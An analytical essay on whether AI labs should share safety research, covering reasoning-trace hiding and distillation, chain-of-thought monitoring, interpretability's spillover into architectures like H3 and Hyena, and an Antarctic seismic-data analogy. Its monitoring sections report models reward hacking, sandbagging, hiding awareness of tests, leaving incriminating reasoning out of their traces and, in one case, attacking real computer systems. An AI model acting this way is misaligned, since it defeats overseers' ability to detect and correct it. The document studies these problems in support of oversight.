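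### What a competitor gains from traces

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions, saves its reasoning traces and answers, and trains the student to predict this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A trace of 5,000 tokens gives the student 5,000 predictions to learn from, whereas reinforcement learning on final answers gives it one reward per attempt, and only after it has found a solution by itself.

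DeepSeek demonstrated this with its own model, R1. Guo and colleagues generated 800,000 samples with R1 and used them to train six smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, without reinforcement learning. The table compares some of the results with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models from before R1. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH, 500 problems |
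| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 78.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's outputs | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's outputs | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's outputs | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% |

Of the two 32B models, the one trained on R1's reasoning traces scored 72.6% on the AIME, while the other reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took far more computing. Despite its strong maths scores, the smallest student scored only 16.9% on a coding benchmark, about half as much as GPT-4o, so it had picked up a narrow skill.

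R1's students learned from traces and answers together, so it is unclear how much the traces added. OpenAI later came closer to measuring this on coding and defensive security tasks. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that students that learned from exact traces did better than students that learned from summaries. OpenAI had an interest in that result, since it supports the company's policy of showing only summaries, but it fits how distillation works, because a summary leaves out most of the steps that a student would imitate.

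Copying can also be a safety problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on distillation describes reasoning traces as a prime target and warns that a copy can have the abilities of the original without its safeguards.

### What researchers from rival labs asked for in 2025

In July 2025, researchers from several competing labs jointly argued for keeping reasoning traces useful to overseers. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), had 41 authors, 22 of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. They wrote as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

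Their main argument starts from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models. For each token, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers. The model can carry a result from the top layers back to the bottom only by writing it as text and reading it back. A long calculation must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, although they could manage without it.

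Monitors were already reading models' reasoning traces for signs of misbehaviour. Models that cheated in training sometimes wrote "Let's hack" in their traces. Reading traces had also helped researchers find faulty tests and notice when models realised they were being tested. Korbak and colleagues warned that a trace can leave out important reasoning, so an innocent-looking one doesn't prove that a model is safe.

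They also thought developers could easily lose this kind of oversight. Heavier reinforcement learning might make traces less readable, and new designs might let models reason without text. They worried about process supervision too, because rewarding a trace for its style or for inoffensive content could make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches decisions. OpenAI's Bowen Baker co-wrote both this paper and *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which had called process supervision "inherently safer". The two positions are compatible, since the 2023 experiments rewarded correct mathematics and did not train the model that wrote the solutions. The 2025 paper also accepts that losing some monitorability could be worthwhile if process supervision made models much better aligned.

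The paper recommended that developers create standard tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can catch a model's misbehaviour. Developers would run the tests regularly and publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. They would also consider the scores when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

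None of this was binding on any company, and the paper did not recommend that labs share traces, monitoring software or training methods. It did not recommend for or against showing traces to users, because a company whose traces are public might feel pressure to train its models to write traces that look safe.

Labs can do what the paper recommended without losing much competitive advantage. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from a score for how readable its reasoning is, though a bad score could be embarrassing. Much of this work has stayed public. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed measuring whether a reader can follow a reasoning trace and whether the trace covers the reasoning needed for the answer. It included a prompt that any capable language model can use to do the scoring.

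OpenAI has also published research on the subject while keeping its own traces hidden. In March 2026 it introduced a test of how well models can control what they write in their traces, and reported that they are bad at it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents this as reassuring for anyone who relies on monitoring. The company later published a less reassuring result about GPT-6 Astra, one of its main products. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

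### Who can read the traces in late 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now all hide their models' raw reasoning traces. Google used to show Gemini's traces but replaced them with summaries. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind calls the change "purely cosmetic" and says that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app. Developers who had used the traces to debug their own software disagreed.

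Anthropic moved away from showing full reasoning more gradually. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning. For the first Claude 4 models and Sonnet 4.5, the company said it usually showed the whole trace and summarised only the longest ones. The system card of a newer Opus model omits that statement, as a commenter points out in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*. The full traces still available to the public come mainly from open-weight models such as R1.

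The stated reasons for hiding reasoning traces have shifted towards safety. In 2024 OpenAI openly listed competitive advantage as a reason. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described distillation as a safety issue and the protection of exact traces as important for cybersecurity. O’Shei explains the concern that abilities such as offensive hacking could pass to other models. Schneier's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026) offers some independent support, quoting research that found hazardous information in hidden traces even where the model had refused the request in its visible answer. The same research also lists protecting intellectual property as a reason for hiding traces.

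OpenAI also has competitors to worry about. In July 2026 it found a coordinated effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that extracted reasoning can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. The effort had grown to 15,000 suspicious users by the time OpenAI stopped it, and the company attributed a core part of the activity to people working for the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no evidence for this attribution and that it shared information about the incident with the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI has since tightened its defences. In an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

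These defences also keep out people who want to check the models. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it, because it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. The defences also hinder research, since much of what is known about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, comes from reading traces, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS. The commenter who noticed Anthropic's change also thought Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces looked unusually clear while they were public, but never measured this, and now nobody outside Google can do so with the public product.

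Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) explore a compromise in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They alter reasoning traces so that a student model learns less from them, and add a hidden mark that can later reveal copying. This could suit a customer who wants an explanation of an answer, but it would be less useful to an overseer, who needs the model's original words.

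Managed access would serve overseers better. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models before their release and studies how well monitors can oversee them. In December 2026, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. A lab could show raw traces to testers like these at fairly low commercial risk, because such testers don't sell models. Showing the traces to another lab's safety team would be far riskier, even though that team may have the most practice in reading them.

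## Interpretability research and the design of new models

A model's written reasoning can leave out what matters, and labs now hide most of it from outsiders. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer. If they succeed, an overseer could catch a model that plans to cheat without writing the plan down. But engineers who understand how a model works may also find it easier to build a better one. The best-known example began with a small discovery about how models repeat text.

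### How an induction head works

A transformer contains many attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens while the model processes the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) described induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again.

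Suppose a user's story has a character called Tarnova, a name the model never met in training and splits into two tokens, "Tarn" and "ova". When the story reaches "Tarn" a second time, the model can complete the name in three steps:

1. At the first mention, a head in an earlier layer added a note to the position of "ova", recording that "Tarn" came just before it.
2. At the second "Tarn", the induction head compares the current token with all such notes and finds the match at "ova".
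3. The head copies "ova" forward, which makes it the likely next token.

By repeating these steps, a model can reproduce a whole sentence it has seen only once. This is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model learns from its prompt instead of from training. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic made the bolder claim that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in general, including in large models. In-context learning is commercially important because customers rely on it whenever they put examples or documents in a prompt.

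A later experiment supports a narrower version of the claim. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off the induction heads of three small models that had learned to predict artificial sequences of tokens. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so it probably had another way to do the task. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

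### What H3 and Hyena took from interpretability

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because each head compares every token with all the earlier ones. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons, and one of 2,000 needs about two million. State space models avoid this by reading from left to right and updating a memory of fixed size. In 2022 they needed less computation than transformers on long texts but were worse at language, and Fu, Dao and colleagues tried to find out why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022).

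The team used two artificial tests, citing Olsson and colleagues for the idea that the skills they measured account for most in-context learning. In the induction test, a special marker appears in a string of tokens and again at the end, and the model has to give the token that followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, the string consists of pairs followed by the first token of one pair, and the model has to give the second. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2. Existing state space models did badly, and the team concluded that they could not remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens that are far apart.

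The team's new design, H3, has both. It combines a short memory of the last few tokens with a long memory that can span the whole text, and uses multiplication as a gate between them. When H3 reads the 2 in the example, the short memory shows that the previous token was "a", so the gate lets the 2 into the long memory. When "a" returns at the end, a second gate lets the 2 out. An induction head does much the same thing using attention.

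The test scores in the table come from tiny two-layer models. Random guessing would score 5% on induction and 25% on recall. The perplexity figures come from models with about 125 million parameters, run on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 is like choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

| Design | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity |
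| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S4D, an older state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3's designers had learned from the tests what was missing, and the model closed most of the gap to the transformer. But the result that attracted the most attention, a hybrid that beat the transformer, owes less to interpretability. Gated State Spaces failed the induction test almost completely, yet with two attention layers added, its perplexity came within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid's. A layer designed for recall seems to add little once a model has some attention to handle recall. The tests were also an imperfect guide to language ability, since Gated State Spaces did worse than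 S4D on both but had better perplexity.

Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. That speed came from the fixed-size memory, which state space models had before anyone described induction heads.

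Some of the same researchers then helped to design Hyena, which uses no attention. It alternates between long convolutions, which mix each token with earlier ones using weights that depend on distance, and multiplications that depend on the text. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) relied more on artificial tests than the H3 team had. They added counting, arithmetic and other tasks, made the recall test harder, and used the results to choose between versions of their design. On recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 0.6%. Designs ranked in the same order on these tests as on real text, so researchers could use the tests to try out ideas with little compute before training a full language model.

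At about 350 million parameters, Hyena nearly matched a GPT-style transformer (a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1) with just under a fifth less training computation. A smaller version saved almost no computation. Hyena ran 100 times as fast as an optimised version of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but it was slower on texts of a few thousand tokens. Poli and colleagues trained only language models with fewer than a billion parameters.

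Neither H3 nor Hyena is known to run in a leading commercial model, although the biggest labs no longer publish enough about their architectures to rule it out. Researchers did continue to test for induction. *Mamba* (2023), which describes a later state space model, reports training models on an induction task, on which H3 and Hyena soon stopped improving.

Interpretability research made a fairly modest contribution to these designs. It gave the designers a reason to care about recall and a way to test for it. One of the two original tests, associative recall, was older than the discovery of induction heads, since Fu and colleagues trace it to a 2016 paper. Anthropic also lost little by publishing, because the first people to use its finding this way were mostly academics, who published their own designs and code.

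### The argument over publishing

H3 and Hyena nevertheless made some people in AI safety wonder whether to keep interpretability research private. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) set out the arguments in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* and asked several researchers for their views. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to work out the steps of a network's computation, as in the Tarnova example.

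Hobbhahn and Chan thought alignment would probably need many people building on one another's work, which is much harder in secret. Publishing also brings criticism, helps newcomers get jobs and draws academics into the field. They knew of only two capability advances that existing interpretability research had led to. Most progress in AI had come from high-level insights and trial and error, without a detailed understanding of networks.

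A contributor named only as Lucius thought interpretability had not helped capabilities because it did not yet work very well. In Lucius's view, researchers who understood a language model well enough to align it could probably also write one by hand, and would learn how to build much stronger ones along the way. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that research more useful for alignment would likely also be more useful for capabilities. They also pointed out that nobody can take back a published insight, and that a few papers account for most of the impact. A series of harmless publications is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

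How much interpretability has improved capabilities depends partly on what counts as interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford includes the informal analysis that engineers do when a model behaves oddly. He credits the long study of attention mechanisms, including the strangely large values found in them, with many fundamental improvements to models. Under this broader definition, interpretability has improved capabilities a good deal, but much of that work was never safety research, and safety researchers could not have stopped it by keeping their own findings private.

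Hobbhahn and Chan proposed a middle course called differential publishing. If work had high potential to improve capabilities, researchers would first show it to a few trusted people. They would publish the rest widely. Foundational insights about how networks compute would need the most care. Methods for detecting something inside a model would need less, and another example of a known kind of circuit would need very little.

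Nate Soares wanted to go further and said that if he had "magic coordination powers", he would create a large community that shared its research freely among members, kept it from the rest of the world and promised not to use it to advance capabilities. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, opposed secrecy and thought the choice of project mattered more. He argued that if a result would be harmful to publish, the researcher should probably have worked on something else.

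In the comments, someone asked how a closed community would work beyond a single organisation, and a supporter of secrecy admitted to having no better idea than keeping findings within one research group. Another commenter defended openness by comparing interpretability tools with open-source software, which improves because thousands of people use it, complain and fix small things. This commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in return for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

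I find the software comparison the stronger argument for tools, but it does not settle the case of a rare foundational insight.

### What the labs did next

The large labs did not adopt Soares's plan. In January 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations published a shared research agenda, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Rival teams also learn from each other's papers. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his team's plans were influenced by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested.

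Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards practical safety problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while the need for practical tools had grown. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more.

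Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on interpretability tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The company also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, such as Claude's attacks on real computer systems, and wants to use it to catch misbehaviour during training. These uses make a model safer to sell, but there is little public evidence that a frontier lab has used interpretability to make one more capable.

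That could change with reward hacking, where detecting bad behaviour also improves the product. Wu and Tang had already lowered the reward when a small model's internal activity showed signs that it was taking a shortcut. Goodfire, which sells interpretability software, has built probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to detect reward hacking as it happens. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents this as a way to monitor models at scale, and the company published a full paper on it. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to wait for independent tests. Hobbhahn and Chan would have put probes among the safer things to publish, because probes reveal little about how to design a network, but a probe that makes coding models cheaper to train is still valuable to a competitor.

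Training against such a detector also carries a safety risk. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that models trained to pass published tests for deception might pass them and still deceive in other ways. A lab could therefore reasonably keep some detectors private, even from people it trusts not to copy its products.

So far, the turn to practical work has not visibly reduced publication. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described a new version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a tool for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The new version incorporates an improvement from the R-lens, a variant described on LessWrong after Anthropic published the original. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also released the code and the finished lenses.

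Anthropic had been similarly open in May with a tool called a natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and a second model to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Both models earned a higher reward for a closer reconstruction, so the description had to contain real information about the activity. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped the company's auditors find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

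Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with trained autoencoders for popular open models. Releasing the autoencoders for Claude would have been much riskier commercially, because both halves of an autoencoder start out as copies of the model they explain. Anyone who received Claude's would have something close to Claude itself. Competitors can still use the code to build autoencoders for their own models.

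## The Antarctic minerals convention and the exchange of survey data

Research into how a model works can help people make it safer or build a stronger one, and the research may not show which will happen. Geologists in Antarctica have had a similar problem since the 1970s, because one seabed survey can reveal both the history of the ice sheet and a good place to drill for oil. Governments first wrote mining rules that let prospectors keep valuable data secret, but those rules never took effect. In 1991 the governments banned mining instead and endorsed a library through which researchers share their surveys.

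### One survey, two uses

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the treaty set those claims aside so that everyone could do research there. Under Article III, countries exchange their scientific observations and results and make them freely available "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", with no deadline for doing so.

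The treaty does not cover mining, which its negotiators thought it too early to discuss. The subject came up in 1970, when prospecting companies asked about surveying the ocean around Antarctica, according to the introductory note to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, in a US State Department handbook.

Oil companies rely on seismic surveys. A ship tows airguns that release bursts of compressed air, and the sound travels into the seabed and bounces off the boundaries between layers of rock. A long cable of underwater microphones picks up the echoes, which a computer turns into a cross-section of the rock along the ship's route. Climate researchers can search the cross-section for sediment left by ancient glaciers, and oil companies can search the same one for thick sediment and for folds that might trap oil.

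The State Department note says that geological research would sometimes use methods "virtually indistinguishable" from those of prospecting, but gives two differences. Scientists had to announce their expeditions in advance and make their observations freely available. So a survey counted as science partly because the people who ran it shared the results. This test was easy to pass while the results had no commercial value, but oil would have given countries a reason to withhold them.

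In 1977 the treaty countries urged everyone to refrain from exploiting minerals while they worked on rules. The formal negotiations took six years.

### What the 1988 convention let prospectors keep secret

The 20 countries that then had a vote under the treaty, known as consultative parties, adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* in Wellington in June 1988. It divided mineral activity into three stages. Prospecting meant looking for promising areas, with no drilling deeper than 25 metres. Exploration meant examining a particular deposit, and development meant exploiting it. A government, a state agency, a company or a joint venture could take part at any stage if a member country sponsored it.

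Prospecting did not require permission. The sponsoring country only had to give nine months' notice, describing the area, the minerals sought, the methods and the likely environmental effects, and then report once a year.

Getting permission to explore was much harder. Every member of a new commission first had to agree to open the area, so any one country could block it. A committee of ten countries then had to approve the terms, with majorities among both the countries that claimed territory and those that did not. No one could apply until the members had agreed on separate rules about liability for damage. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1989), in *The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, expected starting exploration to be difficult, but thought companies still preferred these rules to having none.

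Article 16 of the convention repeated the promise of free availability in nearly the same words as Article III of the treaty, then made an exception for prospecting data of commercial value. Article 37 set out how the exception worked:

- The operator could keep commercially valuable data to itself, and neither the advance notice nor the annual reports had to reveal any.
- The sponsoring country had to make the basic data available within 10 years of the year of collection, unless it certified that the data still had commercial value.
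- The country had to review that judgement regularly, and the commission could limit how long the secrecy lasted.
- Interpretations of the data, such as a map of likely oil fields, were exempt from the 10-year rule.

If a company had surveyed a stretch of seabed in 1992, its government would have had to release the measurements by the end of 2002, or certify that they were still commercially valuable and keep them secret longer. Until the commission set a limit, the government could have kept renewing the secrecy for as long as it thought the measurements had commercial value.

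The exception was meant to protect a company's investment in prospecting. Prospecting gave the company no right to the minerals it found, so the main return it could expect was exclusive use of its survey data. If it had to publish the survey straight away, a competitor could use the results to apply for the same area without paying for a ship.

The convention also gave countries a small reward for sharing information. When the commission chose the committee for an area, it had to include countries that had contributed substantial information about that area. But a country that asked the commission to open an area could leave commercially valuable data out of its request. The other members would then have had to vote without seeing the best evidence of what was there.

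### Why the convention never took effect

The convention needed ratification by 16 of the 20 consultative parties. As the Office of Technology Assessment explained, these had to include the United States, the Soviet Union, and all seven countries with territorial claims. The rule followed from the plan for each area's committee to include any country that claimed the area. Without Australia, which has the largest claim, the members could not have set up a proper committee for much of the continent.

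In 1989 Australia and France refused to sign the minerals convention and pressed for a ban on mining. Either refusal alone would have stopped the convention. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* lists 19 signatures and no ratifications.

The environmental movement, which people often credit with this outcome, had not stopped the 20 consultative parties from adopting the convention by consensus in 1988. Greenpeace had by then campaigned for years and had run its own Antarctic base since 1987.

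Two accidents in early 1989 strengthened the campaigners' case against the convention. In January the Argentine supply ship Bahía Paraíso ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked fuel, and in March the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled crude oil off Alaska. But East Germany, China, Czechoslovakia and Japan all signed the convention after both accidents, so the spills don't fully explain why it failed.

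Of the 20 consultative parties that had adopted the text, 14 signed it. Belgium, India, Italy and West Germany stayed out along with Australia and France, though some of these four may have seen little point in signing an agreement that could no longer take effect. Developing countries outside the treaty had a different objection. They thought Antarctica belonged to everyone and that a small group of governments had no right to decide who could mine it.

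The convention failed because of disputes over whether to allow mining at all and who should control it, not over data sharing, and there is no sign that the confidentiality rules in Article 37 played a part. Another kind of secrecy did some harm. Klaus Dodds, who studies polar politics, told the South African news outlet Daily Maverick (*Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty consultative meeting*, 2026) that "secrecy and opacity" had worsened the treaty countries' loss of legitimacy over minerals in the 1980s.

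### The mining ban and how it could end

In October 1991 the treaty countries signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection, usually called the Madrid Protocol. It came into force in January 1998. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research, so it rules out prospecting as well as mining.

The mining ban has no end date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. Before 2048, changing it requires the agreement of every consultative party (now 29). From January 2048, any one of them can call a conference to review the Protocol. The conference could amend the ban by a majority of the parties, if that majority included three quarters of the 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991. The amendment would take effect only after three quarters of the current consultative parties had ratified it, including all 26 of those countries. Even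 then, the ban would stay in place until binding rules on mining were in force.

Any country can also withdraw from the Protocol, with two years' notice, if a conference adopts an amendment that has not taken effect three years later. The earliest exit by this route is therefore around 2053. Daily Maverick (2023) quotes a US congressional committee's 1992 explanation that the United States would accept an indefinite ban but not a permanent one, and that it made the withdrawal clause a condition of signing.

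The ban therefore made Antarctic oil worthless to companies for at least 50 years, though a government planning further ahead might still want to know where the oil is.

### The seismic library

In April 1991, six months before the signing in Madrid, researchers from the countries that ran seismic surveys met in Oslo and agreed to set up the Antarctic Seismic Data Library System. The treaty countries adopted its guidelines later that year. *Advances through collaboration* (Wardell, Childs and Cooper, 2007) describes the guidelines as a balance between the collectors' rights to their data and the access that the treaty promises to everyone else.

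For the first four years, only the people who had collected the data could use it. They then sent it to the library, which had 12 branches in 10 countries. From the fourth year to the eighth, other researchers could use the data only in joint projects with the collectors. These researchers had to offer the collectors authorship of any paper and a copy of everything they produced from the data, and they could not use the data commercially. After eight years, the data was open to everyone.

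The library has since shortened the first stage. According to SCAR, the international scientific committee that oversees the library, institutions must now submit basic details of a survey straight after the voyage and the data within two years.

| Rules | Who can use new data | When it opens to everyone | Can commercial value delay this? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Not specified | No date set | Not addressed |
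| Minerals convention, 1988 (never in force) | The operator | Within 10 years of the year of collection | Yes, if the sponsoring country certifies it |
| Seismic library, original terms | The collector, joined by research partners after year 4 | After 8 years | No |
| Seismic library, current terms | The collector, joined by research partners once the data is in the library, due by year 2 | After 8 years | No |

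The best evidence on compliance is a table compiled in July 2006 and published in *The Antarctic Seismic Data Library System for Cooperative Research (SDLS)* (Wardell, Childs and colleagues, 2007). Countries had collected about 278,000 kilometres of survey lines before 2002, and the library counted 71% of that distance as received. The true share was probably closer to two thirds, because the count includes some Russian and Norwegian surveys that the accompanying list of voyages does not show as delivered.

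Japan and Australia had delivered all the survey data that was due, and the United States had delivered about 84%. Russia had delivered between 56% and 71%, depending on how one treats the doubtful surveys. Germany had delivered about a third, and Spain and China had delivered nothing.

The Japan National Oil Corporation collected all of Japan's 48,980 kilometres. It had perhaps the most obvious commercial reason of any contributor to keep its data secret, but it delivered its 1982 to 1988 surveys soon after the ban and the library were established, between October 1992 and September 1993. Nearly two thirds of its data arrived later, in a single batch dated January 2003 that included a survey from 1980–81.

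By contrast, much of the missing German data belonged to public research institutes, which did not sell oil. Scientists may hold data back because they want to publish first, or because preparing old tapes for other people is dull work that earns no credit. Data can also be lost during the delay. The list records two Soviet surveys from the early 1980s whose tapes were no longer readable, and a third, from 1990–91, that was unusable.

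Despite the gaps, Wardell and colleagues credit the library with helping scientists choose seabed drilling sites off the Antarctic Peninsula and in Prydz Bay. They think these projects would probably have taken longer without it. Sharing data also reduces the need to survey the same area twice, and so exposes whales and seals to less noise.

More recently, SCAR has called the collection "an almost complete library", but without giving percentages. The rules appear to depend on goodwill. SCAR says that institutions "must" submit their data, but USAP-DC, a US data centre for polar research, says only that they "are requested" to.

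### The dispute over Russian surveys

The ban did not solve the old problem of telling research from prospecting, and Russia's surveys have raised it again. The state geological company Rosgeo runs them with its ship Akademik Alexander Karpinsky. In February 2020 the company announced that the basins it had identified might hold about 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas, or 511 billion barrels (Coleman, 2024).

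The figure attracted wide attention in Britain in May 2024, when a parliamentary committee was examining British interests in Antarctica. Some of the concern was about the Weddell Sea, part of which Britain claims. Daily Maverick (2024) had counted six seasons of Russian hydrocarbon surveys there since 2011. But the 2020 announcement mainly described work in the Riiser-Larsen Sea, off land claimed by Norway, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK's Parliament Probes Russian Oil Exploration in Antarctica*.

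A large estimate also doesn't mean that anyone could profitably extract the oil. A 1992 US Geological Survey study, which Coleman cites, put Antarctica's total recoverable oil at about 19 billion barrels, of which only 6 billion were in fields big enough to be worth developing. These figures are hard to compare with the Russian estimate, which includes gas and counts potential resources, whether or not they are recoverable.

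Dodds told the committee of a worry that Russia's data collection "could be construed to be prospecting". Rosgeo replied that all its work in Antarctica was scientific and complied with Article 7. The British Foreign Office said it had no evidence of a breach, and that Russia had repeatedly assured the treaty meetings that the surveys were for science. Daily Maverick (2025) notes that Jane Rumble, head of the Foreign Office's polar department, gave the committee no evidence of these assurances.

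At the same inquiry, the chair asked ministers whether British science in Antarctica was "just a cover for our geopolitical purposes" (Environmental Audit Committee, transcript of *The UK and the Antarctic Environment*, 2024). A minister answered that the science was valuable in itself but also gave Britain a presence there. Many countries probably have similarly mixed motives for their Antarctic programmes, which makes it hard to judge from a country's motives whether it has broken the ban.

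The State Department note suggests a more practical test, which is whether Russia shares the results. Under the library's terms, data from a 2011 survey should have been open to everyone by 2019. Data from the 2023–24 season was due at the library by 2026 and can stay restricted until 2032. Meeting these dates would support Russia's case much better than assurances can. Sharing still wouldn't prove that Russia's purpose was purely scientific, because it could search the data for signs of oil before anyone else saw it and keep its interpretations secret.

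The treaty meetings have not resolved the dispute. Their decisions require unanimity, so Russia could block any finding against itself. At the latest meeting, in Hiroshima in May 2026, China and Russia opposed special protection for emperor penguins, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*. The *Host Country Communiqué* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions neither minerals nor seismic surveys. It says the meeting urged governments to make better use of the treaty's electronic system for exchanging information, and welcomed a US report on an inspection of sites that included Russian, Chinese, Indian and Australian stations. Inspectors can see what equipment a station has, but they can learn little from it about what a government plans to do with its seismic data.

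Outsiders also learn little about what countries tell one another at these meetings. The rules require a public opening session, but Daily Maverick found no public broadcast of it in 2025 or 2026. At the 2025 meeting in Milan, delegates discussed the region's highest krill catch in decades, weeks before a leak brought it to public attention. At the same meeting, the Netherlands, Australia and South Korea proposed making the meetings gradually more open.

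### Could AI labs take away the commercial reward?

The Antarctic ban reduced what von Hippel called ΔR, the extra profit a firm makes from having know-how to itself. The Japanese oil company's deliveries suggest that this encouraged sharing. But the ban and the library began in the same year, so their effects are hard to separate. Some sharing came earlier, since the list of voyages gives January 1990 as the delivery date for two American surveys. The German gaps show that taking away the profit is not enough if researchers still care about credit or lack the time to prepare their data. The library's period of exclusive use and its rules on authorship dealt with the worry about credit.

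Governments also sacrificed fairly little by giving up Antarctic minerals. Nobody was mining there, any oil would have been very expensive to extract, and the withdrawal clause meant that they weren't giving the minerals up forever.

For AI labs, the equivalent would be to stop selling the abilities that a safety finding improves. A lab that found a way to keep its coding model from cheating would have to stop selling coding models, a large and growing business. No lab is likely to agree to this, and customers would lose a useful product.

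Labs could try something narrower, such as sharing a safety test on condition that nobody uses it to train a model, much as the library bans commercial use of restricted data. An oil company that broke the library's ban would eventually have to bring a drilling rig to Antarctica, where other countries would notice. But a lab could train on a shared test inside its own data centre, and its competitors might never find out. The condition on safety tests would probably work only if labs let an outside auditor examine their training runs.

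Survey data also stays useful for longer than training methods do. An eight-year-old survey still describes the same rock, but few labs would have much use for a training method from 2018. A delay long enough to protect a lab's profits could therefore leave little worth sharing.

Governments also had obligations to one another under the treaty, and they paid for most of the research. They could ask their institutes to send data to a library even when the institutes gained nothing from it. Frontier labs are mostly private companies, and no treaty obliges them to exchange results.

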